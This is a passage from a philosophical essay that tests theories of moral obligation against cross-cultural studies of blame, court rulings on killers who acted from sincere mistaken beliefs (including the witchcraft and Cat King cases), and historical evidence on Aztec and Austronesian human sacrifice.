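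Daigle and Demaree-Cotton note in *Blame Mitigation* that findings like these have led some philosophers to favour theories that base responsibility on a person's deep self over theories like Wolf's, which base it on the ability to recognise moral reasons. But the experiments show only which considerations people use when they assign blame. Shoemaker himself grants, in Oxford University Press' *Being true to your true self*, that what ordinary people think about responsibility might be irrelevant to a more considered theory of it. The experiments still count against Wolf's appeal to common intuition, because that was a claim about what people think.

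### Mistakes in ten societies

Most research on how intentions affect moral judgement has studied people from rich industrial countries. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, compared Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine with eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers. They told 322 people about a man who hits someone, poisons a well, takes another person's bag or breaks a food taboo. In some versions he acts on purpose or has a motive, and in others he acts by accident or has a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much he should be punished or rewarded, and what others would think of him.

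Across all ten societies combined, when an agent acted intentionally or had a motive, the odds of a rating one point more severe were about five times as high. The effect was largest in the two Western samples, and there was no significant effect overall among the Himba or the people of Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

The researchers also used stories in which a man hits someone because of a false belief. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes one in which the man wrongly thinks that someone is attacking his son. People in Los Angeles treated justified mistakes as a nearly complete excuse for hitting someone, poisoning a well or taking a bag, but people in most other societies did not. In some societies, people judged a man who poisoned the water with something he thought was safe to be as bad, or nearly as bad, as one who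 knew it was poison. If they judged the first priest in the same way, his sincere fear for the sun would barely excuse him.

In another story, a man hits a weak person to toughen him up and thinks this is praiseworthy, although his community disagrees. He resembles the second priest more than Jenny or Grace does, but his error may not be purely moral. He presumably expects the blow to make his victim stronger, and if it won't, he is also wrong about the facts.

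These results don't show that any society ignores what people believe. Barrett and Saxe point out that every society in the study accepted some reasons for hitting a man, including self-defence and the need to reach a fire. The effect of intention also varied about as much between stories as between societies. On Yasawa, where custom discourages speculating about other people's thoughts, a different study found that prompting people to think about thoughts changed their judgements more than it did elsewhere. Perhaps the islanders can take beliefs into account but don't usually think they should.

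Barrett and Saxe also discuss a survey of historical ethnographies by Cameron Curtin and colleagues. Of 38 societies with relevant records, 16 had a rule that imposed the same penalty or compensation for a harm, usually a death, whether or not anyone intended it. But such a rule may exist to compensate for the victim's loss rather than to condemn the person who caused it. We can think that someone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's window should pay for it without thinking that he acted badly.

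### Fault and disaster in Madagascar

In the ten-society study, intention mattered least for breaking a food taboo. Young and Saxe (2011) had also reported that people weigh intention less for some kinds of wrong than for others. Kupfer and colleagues think this is probably not true of moral judgement in general. In later studies that gave people the same information about intention in each case, intention mattered equally for disgusting and harmful acts, including in Iran, where purity is an important moral value. An accidental breach of a taboo can disgust people even if they don't condemn whoever committed it.

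Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe a similar separation. Both are anthropologists with long fieldwork experience in Madagascar, where people believe that incest brings crop failure, capsized canoes and the death of children, even if the couple didn't know they were related. Astuti and Bloch told some people a story about a brother and sister who are separated at birth, meet as adults and sleep together. Their listeners said that the two were not at fault because they didn't know, but that terrible misfortune would still strike their families.

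The same people distinguish clearly between accidents and deliberate acts in everyday matters. If a woman trips over a neighbour's bucket and breaks it, she apologises and replaces it. If she kicks it over on purpose, there will be a fight, and the village assembly may impose a heavier penalty. So they do take account of what the couple knew, but they think something has happened that matters more than anybody's guilt and that the whole community has to repair.

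An objectivist might see this as blameless wrongdoing, much like Abelard's sin in act without fault. But the evidence comes from conversations and observation, and it mostly concerns what incest causes. Someone can say that an act will bring disaster without claiming that the couple ought to have avoided it. A subjectivist can agree that it would have been far better if they had never met.

### When the authorities approve

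The second priest kills with the approval of his religion, and people who read about him usually live far from his city and long after his time. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) tested how these factors affect moral judgement. They read stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. The stories described clear wrongs, such as a man beating his wife without provocation, raping a stranger or bribing a witness. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", then rated it again supposing that a local authority had said it was not bad, that it happened long ago, or that it happened far away in another society.

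In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely if they happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval softened judgements in four societies, and in the other three the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The study therefore counts against the theory that people everywhere regard serious wrongs as equally wrong regardless of where or when they happen or what those in charge think of them.

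It does not follow that people think the authorities can make an act right, as some cultural relativists hold. Participants may have thought that a man is less to blame for beating his wife if his leaders approve of it. Fessler and colleagues favour an evolutionary explanation based on the interests of the person judging. Condemning someone can be risky, especially if powerful people disagree, and there is little to gain by condemning a stranger in a distant place. If that is why people soften their judgements, the softer judgements reflect the risks of speaking out rather than a view about what the wrongdoer ought to have done.

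For the same reason, counting opinions cannot show whether the second priest ought to kill. Most people surveyed in Los Angeles would probably condemn him, while most in his own city would probably approve. Full subjectivists, objectivists and prospectivists can all accept both results, because none of them holds that an agent's obligations depend on what most people think of him.

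## What courts and the historical record show about sincere killers

Judges have had to decide what should happen to real people who killed because of a false belief, whereas participants in experiments judge invented people and their answers have no consequences. The reasons judges give often involve the distinctions that divide objectivists, prospectivists and subjectivists. However, judges do not rule directly on what the killer morally ought to have done, since they must rely on what lawyers can prove and also want to deter others.

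### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

In countries whose law derives from England's, a hunter who shoots a man in fog because he takes him for a deer can avoid a murder conviction, because he made a mistake of fact. A hunter who knows he is shooting a man, but thinks the law lets him kill trespassers, normally cannot, because his mistake is one of law.

*The Inarticulate Premiss* (1965), an essay in the form of three invented judgments by African appeal judges, cites an English case from 1884. A man named Rose thought his father was about to kill his mother, so he shot him. His mistake was reasonable, so he was not guilty. The essay also quotes the American legal scholar Jerome Hall, who held that such mistakes excuse a person because moral obligation is determined "not by the actual facts but by the actor's opinion ...".

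Hall states a form of subjectivism, but one can accept the rule without accepting his reason for it. An objectivist can say that Rose did wrong but had an excuse. Rose's acquittal fits either explanation, because courts acquit both people who have a full excuse and people who did nothing wrong.

Lawyers have defended the stricter rule about mistakes of law in several ways. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English jurist, thought that courts could seldom find out whether a defendant had been ignorant of the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes admitted that some offenders could not have known the law, but thought that excusing them would encourage others not to learn it. Hall argued that there would be no settled law if its content depended on each defendant's opinion.

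Austin and Holmes were concerned with how to run a legal system, and their reasons could justify punishing someone who had done nothing morally wrong. Hall's argument has a closer parallel in ethics because, like facts-only subjectivists, he lets a person's opinion of the facts count but not the person's opinion of the rules.

Even so, a mistake of law differs from a moral error. The second priest, who kills because he thinks the god deserves blood, may not have misunderstood the law at all. His city's law may require the rite, or he may know that the law forbids it and think that the god's claim matters more.

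### Honest belief and reasonable belief

Courts disagree about whether a mistake of fact must be reasonable. In *R v Gladstone Williams* (1983), Williams had attacked a man to stop what he believed was an assault. The man said he was a police officer making an arrest, but he did not show a warrant card. The English Court of Appeal held that a defendant "must be judged according to his mistaken view of the facts", whether or not the mistake was reasonable.

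*Beckford v The Queen* applied the same rule to a killing. Beckford, a Jamaican policeman, shot a man he thought was armed, but nobody found a gun. The trial judge told the jury that Beckford's belief had to be reasonable, and they convicted him of murder. The Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from Jamaica, quashed the conviction in 1987. It reasoned that someone who genuinely believes in facts that would justify self-defence does not intend to act unlawfully.

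This rule closely matches facts-only subjectivism. A defendant may use only as much force as is reasonable in the circumstances he believes he is in, and the jury decides how much is reasonable. If Beckford had believed that policemen may shoot anyone who insults them, that belief would not have helped him.

Other courts require the belief to be reasonable as well as honest. Under *Yeboah v. The State* (1967), a decision from Ghana, a defendant may be mistaken about the danger to his life only if he had reasonable grounds for his belief. Kato explains in *Functional Psychosis and Witchcraft Fears* that the criminal codes of East Africa excused people who acted under an "honest and reasonable" mistake. This rule resembles half-hearted prospectivism, which combines the agent's evidence about the facts with the true moral standard. But courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have believed,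 and that person may know things the defendant had no chance to learn.

The court in Williams's case added that an unreasonable belief may be a powerful reason to doubt that the defendant really held it, so the two rules differ less in practice than in theory. A court may care about reasonableness only because it cannot directly observe what a defendant believed. In philosophers' imagined cases, we already know that the priest is sincere, so we do not need reasonableness as evidence of his sincerity.

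English law also applies a different rule in civil cases, where punishment is not at issue. After a police officer shot a man dead, the man's family sued the chief constable for battery. The Court of Appeal held that an honest mistake about the need for self-defence was a defence to a civil claim only if it was reasonable, as the New Law Journal reports. The House of Lords agreed. Lord Scott thought that an honest but unreasonable mistake might be enough to spare someone punishment, but not to set aside another person's right to be free from violence. The prisoner on the altar could make the same point about the first priest. But even the civil rule accepts a reasonable mistake as a defence, so it does not go as far as objectivism.

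### Killings of supposed spirits and witches

*Rex v Mbombela* (1933), decided by South Africa's Appellate Division, concerned a man aged between 18 and 20 who lived in a village in the Transkei. Some children looked through a chink in the door of a hut they thought was empty and saw two small feet. Mbombela concluded that a *tikoloshe* was inside. People believed that this evil spirit could look like a little old man and that anyone who looked it in the face would die. He fetched a hatchet, went in and struck at a small shape in the half-light. When he dragged out the body, he found that he had killed his nephew, who was about nine.

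The trial judge accepted that Mbombela sincerely believed he was killing a spirit. But he told the jury that the belief also had to be reasonable, judged by the standard of a reasonable person of Mbombela's age, not an ordinary 18-year-old from his village. The jury convicted him of murder. The appeal court upheld an objective standard, and later judges have quoted its description of the reasonable man as one "of ordinary intelligence, knowledge and prudence". Because of Mbombela's belief, however, it replaced the murder conviction with one for culpable homicide. *Critical Criminal Law* (2018) explains that in South African law murder requires an intention to kill, while culpable homicide requires only negligence.

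His error was purely factual. If he had been right, there would have been no child in the hut, so the rule in Williams's case would have given him a complete defence to murder. A prospectivist might say that he did what he ought, since everyone around him believed in such spirits and the children had described just what one would expect to see. The court reached a harsher result because it judged Mbombela by the standard of a reasonable man who did not share the village's beliefs.

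In *Muhammedu Gadam v. The Queen*, a case before the West African Court of Appeal, a Nigerian man believed that two women had bewitched his wife, who was dying of an infection after a miscarriage. He hit one of them, who was about 80, with a hoe handle, thinking this would break the spell, and she died. The court approved an earlier judge's statement that ordinary members of a defendant's community might share his belief in witchcraft, but that it would be "a dangerous precedent" to call the belief reasonable for that reason. It upheld the murder conviction and left the question of mercy to the executive.

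The court called Gadam's belief unreasonable because such beliefs are dangerous. That is a reason to deter witch killings, but it doesn't show that he misjudged his evidence, since a dangerous belief can still fit the evidence of the person who holds it. Kato objects that judges described defendants who believed in witchcraft as perfectly sane but would not accept that the belief could be reasonable in the defendants' societies.

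Cohan (2011) writes that African courts "invariably" reduce the charge or the sentence in such cases, but Gadam's case is an exception, as is a 1945 case from Tanganyika that Kato describes. Kajuna Mbake stabbed his father to death because he believed his father was killing his child by witchcraft. The court said that a belief founded on "something metaphysical", however honest, was not a mitigating circumstance in law.

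Diwan's *Conflict Between State Legal Norms and Norms Underlying Popular Beliefs* reports that Sudanese courts in the 1930s acquitted a defendant who had killed a human being he believed was a ghost, but convicted another of murder for killing a supposed witch. Facts-only subjectivism partly explains the difference. The first defendant would have killed no one if his belief had been true, whereas the second would still have killed a person and would need a justification for doing so.

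In *Magubane Mkonto v The State* (1971), South Africa's Appellate Division rejected self-defence as a justification for a killing prompted by fear of witchcraft. A young Zulu man believed that a woman had used witchcraft to kill his two brothers, one of whom had been hit by a motor vehicle. He took a cane-knife to her home and asked her to come with him to a diviner. By his account, she refused and told him that he would not see the sun set that day. He killed her, then cut off her head so that she could not rise and bewitch him. The judges assumed in his favour that she had made the threat, but held that they could not treat his fear of supernatural death as reasonable because South African law on self-defence reflected "the thinking of Western civilisation".

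Justice Mamba challenged this reasoning when he tried Ndumiso Shongwe in Eswatini. In 2013, Shongwe found a female relative carrying plants from his cannabis field. He believed she had killed his parents by witchcraft, and she told him that he would die before sunset. He beat her to death with a stick. Mamba thought that a threat of witchcraft was no different from a raised knife, since the person threatened had no other defence against it. He also thought that a rule that treated the belief as unreasonable ignored the norms of the country's people. He convicted Shongwe only of culpable homicide, on grounds of provocation, and asked the Supreme Court whether belief in witchcraft could ever be a complete defence.

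In *Rex vs Ndumiso Lawrence Shongwe* (2022), the Supreme Court of Eswatini refused the defence. The judges stressed that such beliefs had led to the brutal killing of many innocent and defenceless people, and that people with a grievance should use the courts. They did not show that Mamba was wrong about how things looked to Shongwe. Their concern for future victims is a good reason for a court to refuse the defence, but it leaves open whether a person with Shongwe's beliefs ought to have let himself be killed.

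### Lowering the sentence

The Eswatini judges did allow a sincere belief in witchcraft to count as an extenuating circumstance, which makes a murderer's sentence lighter. They relied on a 1948 South African decision, *Rex v Fundakubi*, which defines such a circumstance as one that reduces the killer's guilt "morally albeit not legally". In 1948, an extenuating circumstance could save a murderer from execution. Mkonto received five years in prison.

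This comes close to the objectivist's distinction between wrongness and blame, since the killing is still murder but the killer deserves less punishment. But the court in Fundakubi's case also worried that too much leniency might help the belief in witchcraft survive. *Belief in Witchcraft as a Mitigating Factor in Sentencing* (Hoctor, 2012) shows that later judges gave great weight to deterrence and became less willing to reduce sentences. A heavier sentence may therefore reflect a judge's fear of further killings rather than a view that the killer was more to blame.

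Sincerity alone is not enough to lower the sentence. According to Hoctor, a belief in witchcraft may not count in the killer's favor if, for example, he mainly wanted personal gain, he faced no immediate threat, or the victim was innocent and no danger to him. South African courts have generally refused leniency for *muti* killings, which are committed to obtain body parts for use as medicine. One court said that, for leniency, the killer must have been trying to avert "some great evil" from himself, his family or his community.

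By these standards, the first priest has a mixed case for leniency. He wants to save his community from starvation, but the prisoner threatens nobody. The second priest has no case, because he does not expect the killing to prevent any harm. The courts seem to be lenient because a man who kills a supposed witch is afraid, not because he thinks he is doing his duty.

### Killers who thought that a death was required

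A German case from the 1980s is much closer to the first priest's. The Freie Universität Berlin's *Katzenkönig-Fall* recounts how a woman and her friend used acting tricks and fake mystical rituals to persuade a suggestible policeman that an ancient evil being, the Cat King, was threatening the world. The woman hated the wife of a former boyfriend, and she told the policeman that the Cat King would destroy millions of people unless the wife was given to him as a human sacrifice. The policeman realised that this would be murder and appealed to the commandment against killing, but the others told him that their mission was an exception. He stabbed the wife, who survived.

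The trial court convicted all three of attempted murder. It gave the two deceivers life sentences and the policeman nine years. In 1988, the Federal Court of Justice held that the policeman had made two mistakes. He believed in the Cat King, and he believed he was allowed to kill one innocent person to save many, which German law would not have permitted even if the Cat King had been real. The second was a mistake of law. Hefendehl (2023) explains in *Bewusstsein der Rechtswidrigkeit und Verbotsirrtum* that German law excuses a mistake of law if the offender could not have avoided it, and otherwise allows the judge to reduce the sentence. The court thought the policeman could have avoided this mistake.

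On facts-only subjectivism, the first priest would be in the same position as the policeman if the true moral standard forbade killing one person to save many. The German rule about unavoidable mistakes is more lenient than the common-law rule and resembles Rosen and Zimmerman's view that moral ignorance excuses a person who is not at fault for it.

*Hotema v. United States*, which *The Inarticulate Premiss* describes, is closer to the second priest's case. Hotema killed a supposed witch because he believed that the Bible commanded it. The Supreme Court held that he was guilty if he was sane and simply mistaken about witches, but not if a mental disease had caused his belief. The Court would presumably say the same of a sane priest who was mistaken about gods. But Hotema was also wrong about the facts, since his victim was not a witch.

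The table matches each legal rule with the view of obligation it most resembles.

| Rule | What a court asks | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| Honest belief in self-defence (England, Jamaica) | Was the force reasonable if the facts were as he believed? | Facts-only subjectivism |
| Honest and reasonable belief (Ghana, South Africa, East African codes) | Would a reasonable person also have believed it? | Half-hearted prospectivism |
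| No excuse for a mistake of law (common law) | Did he know what he was doing, whatever he thought the law allowed? | Any view that ignores the agent's moral beliefs |
| Excuse for an unavoidable mistake of law (Germany) | Could he have discovered that the act was forbidden? | Full-blown prospectivism, or objectivism with an excuse |
| Belief in witchcraft lowers only the sentence (South Africa, Eswatini) | Was he sincerely afraid of the victim? | Objectivism, with less blame |

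None of these rules matches full subjectivism, which implies that a killer who thinks he is doing what is best does nothing wrong. This is only weak evidence against full subjectivism, because legislators would have good reason to avoid a rule based on it even if it were true. A court that adopted such a rule would have to acquit every sincere fanatic and anyone who could pass for one.

### What the Aztecs believed

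The Aztecs, who dominated central Mexico when the Spanish arrived in 1519, are the best-known real counterparts of the first priest. In one of their myths, the gods met in darkness at Teotihuacan, and one leapt into a fire and became the sun. The sun would not move across the sky until the other gods gave their lives too. Historians often connect human sacrifice with this story. These historians say the Aztecs believed that people owed their lives to the gods and had to repay them, partly in blood, to keep the world going. One Aztec term for a sacrificial offering means "debt payment".

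Most of the detailed written evidence dates from after the Spanish conquest. The Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled the fullest account, the *Florentine Codex*, with the help of indigenous elders and scholars, and completed it in the 1570s. By then his informants had lived under Christian rule for half a century, and he was studying their old religion to root it out. Spanish writers also had a motive to exaggerate the number of victims, because human sacrifice helped justify the conquest. Archaeologists have since found the remains of a great skull rack near the main temple in Mexico City. It confirms that the Aztecs killed many people and displayed their heads, but we cannot learn from it what the priests thought as they did it.

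If the usual account is right, Aztec priests resembled both invented priests. They feared for the sun, like the first, and felt they owed a debt, more like the second. But they also expected disaster if the debt went unpaid, so they were not acting only because the god deserved it.

A priest who cared only about the debt would still differ from the second priest, who has made no mistake of fact because his god exists and wants blood. If the Aztec gods did not exist, a real priest owed them nothing, and learning this might have been enough to make him stop. To find out whether he had also made a moral error, we would have to know whether he would have gone on killing for a god that existed but would do no harm if it went without blood, and no chronicle records this.

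### Sacrifice and social rank

Real sacrificers may also have had something to gain. In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (*Nature*, 2016), Joseph Watts and colleagues tested whether human sacrifice helps people at the top of a society keep their power. They studied 93 traditional Austronesian societies, a group of related cultures that spread across the Pacific and beyond. Big Think's *Researchers Discover a New Reason Why Ancient Societies Practiced Human Sacrifice* reports that 40 of them had practised human sacrifice.

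The researchers sorted the societies by how far people inherited differences in wealth and status. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did human sacrifice create social stratification?*, they found evidence of sacrifice in 67 percent of the highly stratified societies, 37 percent of the moderately stratified ones and 25 percent of the egalitarian ones. These figures do not show whether sacrifice strengthened the hierarchy or the hierarchy led to sacrifice. To investigate this, Watts and colleagues placed the societies on a family tree and used a statistical model to estimate the order in which sacrifice and rank changed. They concluded that sacrifice made stratified societies less likely to become egalitarian again and more likely to develop strict inherited classes.

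People of high status usually ordered the killings. Watts writes that in Hawaii, a person who had broken a major taboo could offer a slave's life instead of their own if they could afford a slave. Someone who did this may have sincerely believed that breaking the taboo required a death. But they also thought it acceptable for a slave to die in their place, a moral error that benefited them.

Scientific American warns against generalising too far from a study of this kind. The study also concerns what sacrifice did to societies, not why individuals took part. A ritual can keep chiefs in power even if every chief believes in it. The study therefore does not show that the priests were cynical, but it does give us reason to suspect that powerful people found the belief easy to accept and had little wish to examine it.

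The court in Fundakubi's case had a similar suspicion about witch killings, warning that people might use a professed belief in witchcraft to pursue "all sorts of private ends", such as destroying a rival to get his property. Diwan reports that members of the elite in southeastern Cameroon have used the fear of witchcraft to strengthen their authority. But the person who benefits need not be the one who kills. In the Cat King case, the policeman fully believed a story that the woman, who wanted a rival dead, did not believe at all.

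### Whether a purely sincere priest is rare

Some killers seem to have been entirely sincere. Kato describes a case from Kenya in the 1910s. After an epidemic among the Kikuyu, a council of elders tried two men for causing sixteen deaths by magic, found them guilty and had them burnt in a hut. Prosecutors charged 54 people with murder. The judge found that the council had followed native custom and that it did not think it had done "anything but a meritorious act".

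Some of these killers were careful by their own standards. Hoctor mentions a man who consulted four diviners about the cause of his misfortunes. He seems to have made a serious effort, but the consultations could not correct his mistake if all four diviners believed in witchcraft. His case is a problem for Spelman's suggestion that we blame sincere killers for how they formed their beliefs. Another killer seems easier to blame, because he rejected his doctors' diagnosis of tuberculosis and decided on very weak evidence that someone had bewitched him.

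All these people resemble the first priest more than the second, because they thought they were stopping or punishing someone who had done terrible harm. Nobody in these cases had all the facts right and killed only because a god deserved it. Such people, if any have existed, have probably been very rare, and they would be hard to identify from a trial record or a chronicle.

This helps full subjectivists a little, since they will seldom have to say that a real killer did what he ought to do. But it does not answer the human sacrifice objection, which requires only that such a priest be possible. Likewise, Jackson's case of Jill and the three drugs would test objectivism just as well if no doctor had ever faced her choice.
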